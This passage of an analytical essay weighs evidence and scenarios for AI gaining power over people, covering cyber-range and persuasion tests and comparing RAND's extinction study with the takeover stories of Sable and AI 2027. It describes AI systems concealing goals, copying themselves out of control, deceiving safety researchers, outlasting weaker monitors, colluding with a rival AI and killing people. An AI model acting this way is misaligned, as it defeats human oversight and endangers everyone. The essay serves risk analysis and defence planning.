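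These write-ups are a small example of how research ability could give a model power over people. Here the domain is the staff who read them, and the scope is what the staff believe and which experiments they fund next. The attempt, if it was one, failed because the researchers checked the results by hand. As models do more of the research, people will have less time to check each result and may come to rely on other models to do it. The assumption that somebody will notice could then become false even if the models get no better at deception.

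Epoch AI has started to divide AI research into smaller parts, listing over sixty tasks in six categories and rating each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A list like this is more useful for questions about power than a single score for "research ability", because we can ask who would depend on the AI that did each task. For example, an AI that writes code for experiments has less influence over a company than one that decides which experiments to run.

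### Which doubts the evidence has removed

Sceptics can no longer assume that an AI needs a skilled hacker to guide it through a well-secured network, that talking to an AI changes only people's survey answers, or that human professionals write more persuasively than AI. It is also hard to argue that AI is too unreliable to speed up its own development, though the best evidence for the speed-up is partly secret.

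Most of the remaining assumptions are about resistance, and they could be tested sooner in some of the three fields than in others. For networks, AISI could add security staff to its next range, perhaps with AI systems of their own, and measure how often the models still got through. That might show within months whether sceptics are right to rely on defenders noticing the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but its successors succeeded in every run they completed, so we shouldn't assume the flat scores for evasion will stay flat.

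The gap may last much longer for persuasion, even if the ability to close it already exists. Researchers can ask people to sign a petition, but they can't ethically talk an official into giving up real authority or a pensioner into handing over her savings. They can stage such requests, but wary people may behave differently when they suspect a test. Much of the evidence will probably have to come from fraud cases, where investigators more often see the victims who complied than the targets who hung up.

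AI research has more steps between the ability and power over anyone than the other two fields, but counting steps can mislead, because a model that is much better at research may help build one that is better at evasion or persuasion, and so remove doubts about AI's power in those fields. Progress in AI research also makes old test results go out of date, so anyone who relies on a finding about the models of October 2026 needs to consider how long it will hold.

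None of these results refutes Drexler's distinction between capabilities and superpowers, because none of the experiments set an attacker against defenders with equally good AI. The closest thing to evidence is the large number of repairs to Linux and other software, which suggests that defenders can use the same abilities on a large scale, at least where somebody is responsible for the software and its users install the updates.

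The models in Zero Energy made tools that nobody had given them, which is some evidence that intelligence can find resources it lacks, and so is more fungible than most power resources. But tools are the easiest resource for a clever system to supply for itself, since it can make them by thinking and writing code. The experimenters provided the first foothold in the network, the listener's attention and the 3,000 hours on expensive chips. The results also come from different models. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised the donations. One system could probably do both, but to take over, it would have to do them against people who were trying to stop it, and get its own chips.

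## Takeover and extinction scenarios with the steps written out

Researchers can test whether an AI breaks into one network or wins over one willing listener. They can't run an experiment on taking over the world, but they can write out how a takeover might happen, step by step, and judge how likely each step is. Three works from 2025 did this. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is a study by RAND, an American research organisation. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, includes a long story about a takeover. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, tells another story month by month and gives the number of copies of each AI.

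### Could an AI kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the RAND project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. One convincing scenario would disprove it. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a collapse of civilisation that left some people alive.

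The team examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change because people commonly regard these as threats to humanity's existence. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the verdicts:

- *Nuclear war*: the team found no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints and cause extinction.
- *Pathogens*: the team couldn't determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but couldn't rule it out.
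- *Malicious geoengineering*, which means deliberately overheating the planet with very potent greenhouse gases: the team considered this a true extinction threat that might refute the hypothesis, but found it unclear what AI would contribute.

The verdict on geoengineering shows that a scenario can specify the target, the outcome and the means without specifying what the AI contributes. If a hostile government could do the same thing without AI, the scenario is evidence that the gases are dangerous. It becomes evidence about AI only if one does Dahl's subtraction and estimates how much more likely the disaster is with an AI involved than without one.

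In all three scenarios, the team concluded, an AI would fail unless it met four requirements:

1. It has the objective of causing extinction.
2. It controls the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It can persuade people to help, and can hide what it is doing for long enough.
4. It can keep going without people to maintain it.

Carlsmith considered none of his eleven factors essential, but RAND treats two similar ones, secrecy and automated infrastructure, as essential. They differ because RAND is assessing extinction and Carlsmith is assessing disempowerment. Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore have to keep acting after society collapsed, when the power stations and data centres it ran on would probably have shut down.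 In the pathogen scenario, it would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, which Vermeer calls the key limitation. Disempowerment requires much less, since 800,000 scattered survivors would not be in control of the world.

Vermeer says that none of the scenarios RAND studied, all attacks on a world that people still run, could happen by accident. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares expects people to die "as a side effect" of machines using the world's resources for their own ends. The two claims seem to conflict, but Soares is describing what would happen once machines control those resources, even if they don't want people to go extinct.

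*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, similarly argues that those who seize power seldom do so by killing all their subjects. The Netherlands, which had 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI might likewise take control after killing about 0.01 per cent of a population, and it could then cause extinction by any means and at any speed.

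The Observatory is right that takeover could come first and extinction later, and RAND's study doesn't cover that order of events. But the Dutch figure is a poor guide to how many deaths it takes to make people give up. German air raids killed more than 40,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941, and Britain fought on. The Dutch had a German army in their country and could expect most people to survive a surrender. People who believed that an AI meant to kill them all would have no reason to surrender to it.

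The Observatory also complains that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. One reader replied that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should start by naming another strategy. The other two works from 2025 do describe a different path, in which the AI gains control long before it kills everyone.

### Sable and Agent-5

In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, a fictional company called Galvanic sets its new AI, Sable, to work on famous mathematical problems. Sable is not yet a superintelligence, but it has aims its makers didn't intend and conceals them. It gets copies of itself out of the company's control, acquires money and computers, and finds people to work for it. It then causes a pandemic that leaves the survivors more dependent on AI and robots. With these resources it becomes far more intelligent, develops technology beyond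 anything people have, and uses the planet for its own purposes, and nobody survives.

*AI 2027* is about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4's goals are to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it gives almost no weight to what people want. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. DeepCent is only two months behind, and the committee votes 6–4 to continue.

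In AI 2027, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gives officials better advice than they have ever had, and they give it more and more authority. In December 2027 it could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it waits. In 2028 it makes a deal with DeepCent's AI at humanity's expense. According to the summary of AI 2027, the United States then builds robots on a huge scale, and once there are enough of them, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon. AI 2027 also has an ending in which the committee chooses to slow down and people stay in control.

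| | RAND's scenarios | Yudkowsky and Soares's story | *AI 2027*, first ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | An AI that wants extinction | Many copies of Sable | Agent-4 and Agent-5, later with a Chinese AI |
| On whom? | Every human | Its makers, then its helpers, then everyone | A committee, then US officials, then everyone |
| To what end? | Extinction | Sable's own aims, which leave no room for people | Safety and growth for Agent-4 |
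| From what position? | Control of weapons, laboratories or factories | A company's computers, then others it acquires | A trusted place in the leading company, then in government |
| Against what opposition? | Monitors, and survivors who isolate themselves | People who mostly don't know they have an enemy | Worried researchers, weaker AI monitors and a rival state |
| Which step carries the most weight? | Finishing the job without human help | Growing without anyone noticing in time | Keeping people's trust after they have evidence of deception |

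In both stories, the AI needs human maintainers, so it waits until machines can replace them. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without us. But during the wait, Sable has to stay hidden as it grows, and Agent-5 has to keep the trust of people who could shut it down.

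The tests on computer networks make the early steps of Sable's story easier to believe than they were in 2025, but nobody was guarding those networks, so the tests don't show whether Sable could stay hidden. For Agent-5, hiding matters less than the committee's vote. If two of the six members in the majority had voted the other way, OpenBrain would have stopped using Agent-4. AI 2027 adds that its story would make sense even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. If so, Agent-5's intelligence matters mainly because it makes its advice worth having, and most of its power over officials comes from its position, their fear of China, and their existing belief that it was safe.

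*My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that the scenario implicitly assumes the leading AI quickly gains godlike economic and destructive powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. *AI 2027* gives some reasons for the weak defences. The best AI available to the defenders is Agent-5 itself, the older systems that monitor it can't keep up, and the only comparable rival prefers a deal with Agent-5 to an alliance with people. Each of these conditions could turn out differently. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has two strong competitors only a month behind.

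The authors have revised their dates several times. When they published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026 that they now expected AI to write code autonomously in the early 2030s and had set 2034 as the horizon for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace all of a leading company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

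In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. METR's study of Anthropic influenced them most. By their estimate, AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

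All these revisions concern timing. They rest on evidence that AI is speeding up research, which is only weak evidence about how a committee would vote or whether an AI could keep officials' trust for years. Timing does affect the later steps in one way, because the faster AI improves, the less time people have to notice a problem and agree on what to do.

### More steps, more stories

Adding a step to a scenario can never make it more probable, because one more thing has to happen. Readers can easily assume the opposite, since a detailed story often sounds more convincing than a vague one. But the claim that a takeover could happen doesn't depend on any one scenario. If there are many possible scenarios, the chance that at least one comes true can be high even though each is unlikely.

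Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI could take over by any of four routes. Each route has four steps of its own, each with a 0.8 probability of success if the earlier ones succeed. Every route also includes a step in which the AI has to withstand an organised human response, and it has a 0.3 probability of doing so.

1. The probability that all four of a route's own steps succeed is 0.8^4 ≈ 0.41.
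2. With the human response included, the whole route has a probability of 0.41 × 0.3 ≈ 0.123.
3. If the routes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.123)^4 ≈ 0.41. (It is a coincidence that this is the same as in step 1.)
4. But suppose an AI that can't withstand the response on one route can't withstand it on any other. The probability that at least one route gets as far as the response is 1 − (1 − 0.41)^4 ≈ 0.88, and the AI then has to pass the shared step once. The total is 0.88 × 0.3 ≈ 0.26.

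The error grows with the number of routes. Treating ten routes as independent gives 0.73, while counting the shared step once gives 0.30. More routes cannot raise the correct total above 0.3, so thinking of new ways for an AI to attack adds very little to it.

Defenders can also do the most good at the shared steps. In this example, closing one of the four routes completely lowers the total only from 0.26 to 0.24, while reducing the AI's chance of withstanding the human response from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers the total to 0.18. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants had to respond to a robot insurgency. The participants prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan made before the crisis, all of which would help against many routes.

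Real cases would lie between full independence and a step that is exactly the same on every route. A response that could stop a slow build-up of factories might come too late against a sudden attack. People who defeat one AI may also have to defeat a better one the following year. Counting the shared step only once makes a large difference only if that step is doubtful. If the AI had a 0.9 chance of withstanding the response, treating the routes as independent would give 0.84 and counting the step once would give 0.79.

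The same mistake can make people too optimistic. *AI Survival Stories* classifies the ways humanity might survive. If there were four such ways, each with an even and independent chance of failing, all four would fail only one time in sixteen. But fierce competition between companies could make it harder to ban dangerous systems, train AI properly and supervise it, so several ways of surviving might fail together. Assuming independence favours whichever outcome has more routes listed.

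The assumptions that Sable's story and *AI 2027* share therefore deserve more scrutiny than their plots. In both, the copies of the AI work together, no other AI of similar ability defends people, and the people who could have stopped it don't act in time. Good evidence that copies of an AI would betray one another would weaken both stories, while proof that Sable couldn't have caused its pandemic would leave *AI 2027* largely intact.

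### What a story can support

Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that Sable only illustrates their claim, and that other arguments support it. Soares lists five questions a newcomer might ask, and "how would they kill us?" is one of them. The others include how AI systems get smarter and why they would want strange things. His basic argument is that companies grow AI systems rather than design them, that the systems end up with drives nobody chose, and that very capable systems with such drives would rearrange the world in ways we wouldn't survive.

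The reply is fair up to a point, because a flaw in Sable's story doesn't refute the general argument if that argument is sound. But by the same reasoning, the story's vividness isn't evidence for the claim, so a reader who finishes the book more frightened by the pandemic than by the argument has gained no extra reason to believe it.

A story is better evidence that something could happen than that it would. Karnofsky claims that AI systems "could" defeat humanity, and one story in which every step is plausible would be good evidence for that. RAND's hypothesis is the opposite of such a claim, so a single scenario could refute it. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone would die, which no story can establish, because the claim also covers all the other ways things might go.

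Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found the evidence at the time "concerning but inconclusive". Several of the six researchers she interviewed gave more weight to conceptual arguments than to examples, and one guessed at a 60–40 split while admitting to making the figure up. Her review is about whether AI systems will have the wrong goals and seek power. It mostly leaves aside whether they would succeed, which is the part of the argument that Sable's story fills in. Outside the story, the support for that part consists largely of comparisons with chess and with other species, which don't settle what an AI would have to start with.

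*AI 2027* presents its story as more than an illustration. It says "much of the value of our project would be lost" if it had only made an abstract claim about intelligence finding a way to win. The project held about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the parts of governments and companies, and got comments from more than 100 people. It also invited readers to write their own branches from the point where they thought the story first went wrong.

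Writing out the steps makes hidden assumptions visible, which is close to what Baldwin wanted from specification. For example, many people reject takeover stories because they don't believe a machine could talk anyone into betraying their country. The authors aren't sure that even a superintelligence could do this to a typical person, so they wrote a story that doesn't depend on it. Anyone who still rejects the story must reject another part of it, such as the officials' willingness to rely on a system that its own makers suspect.

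### Whether high stakes excuse vagueness

Some people would say the stakes are too high to wait for details like these. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* argues that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. People can find out what went wrong after most disasters and do better next time, but extinction would leave nobody to do so.

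High stakes are a good reason to act on a small probability. Suppose one measure would lower the chance of extinction from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and another would lower the chance of a disaster that kills ten million people from 50 per cent to 25 per cent. Even counting only the eight billion people now alive, the first would save 80 million lives on average, and the second would save 2.5 million. The Sprouts' advice to drop remote contingencies works badly when one of them would be much worse than the others.

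The calculation assumes, however, that we know which measure lowers the chance of extinction. Baldwin criticises worst-case analysis because preparing for the worst can weaken a country's defences against likelier harms. This fits his wider view that an asset in one situation can become a liability in another. In *AI 2027*, two decisions each protect OpenBrain against one catastrophe but make another more likely. The company is so worried about Chinese spies that it puts Agent-4, a superhuman hacker, in charge of its cybersecurity. The committee later keeps Agent-4 running because it fears that China will take the lead.

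RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) urges Washington to identify practical steps that would both reduce the risks and strengthen American competitiveness. Some steps, such as better protection against the theft of AI models, might do both. But the United States should build more capable systems quickly if the worst case is losing a race, and doing so may be the most dangerous choice if the worst case is losing control of the systems.

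Precautions against takeover can have the same drawback. In the slower ending of *AI 2027*, the United States merges its leading AI projects and brings in outside supervision. This might make it easier to stop a dangerous system, but it would also give a smaller group more power. Alexander expects that if AI serves its makers, power will by default go to fewer than a hundred technology oligarchs and members of the US executive branch. Someone whose top priority is avoiding extinction might accept this, but permanent rule by a small group would also be hard to correct.

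The likelier harms should not necessarily come first. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* argued in July 2025 that they should when resources are limited. It relied partly on signs that language models had stopped improving quickly, but later progress has made that argument outdated. Putting urgent problems first is also a poor rule for a danger that people have to prepare for, because a plan for responding to a takeover is useless if officials start writing it afterward.

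Vermeer rejects shutting down AI development as a precaution, because people highly value its benefits. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. Baldwin's criticism hardly applies to these measures, because they also protect people against likelier harms. But the first three would do little about the events of *AI 2027*, in which nobody uses a weapon until people have already lost control. Preventing those events would require giving the worried researchers the authority to switch off Agent-4, and keeping Agent-4 from running the security system that was supposed to contain it.
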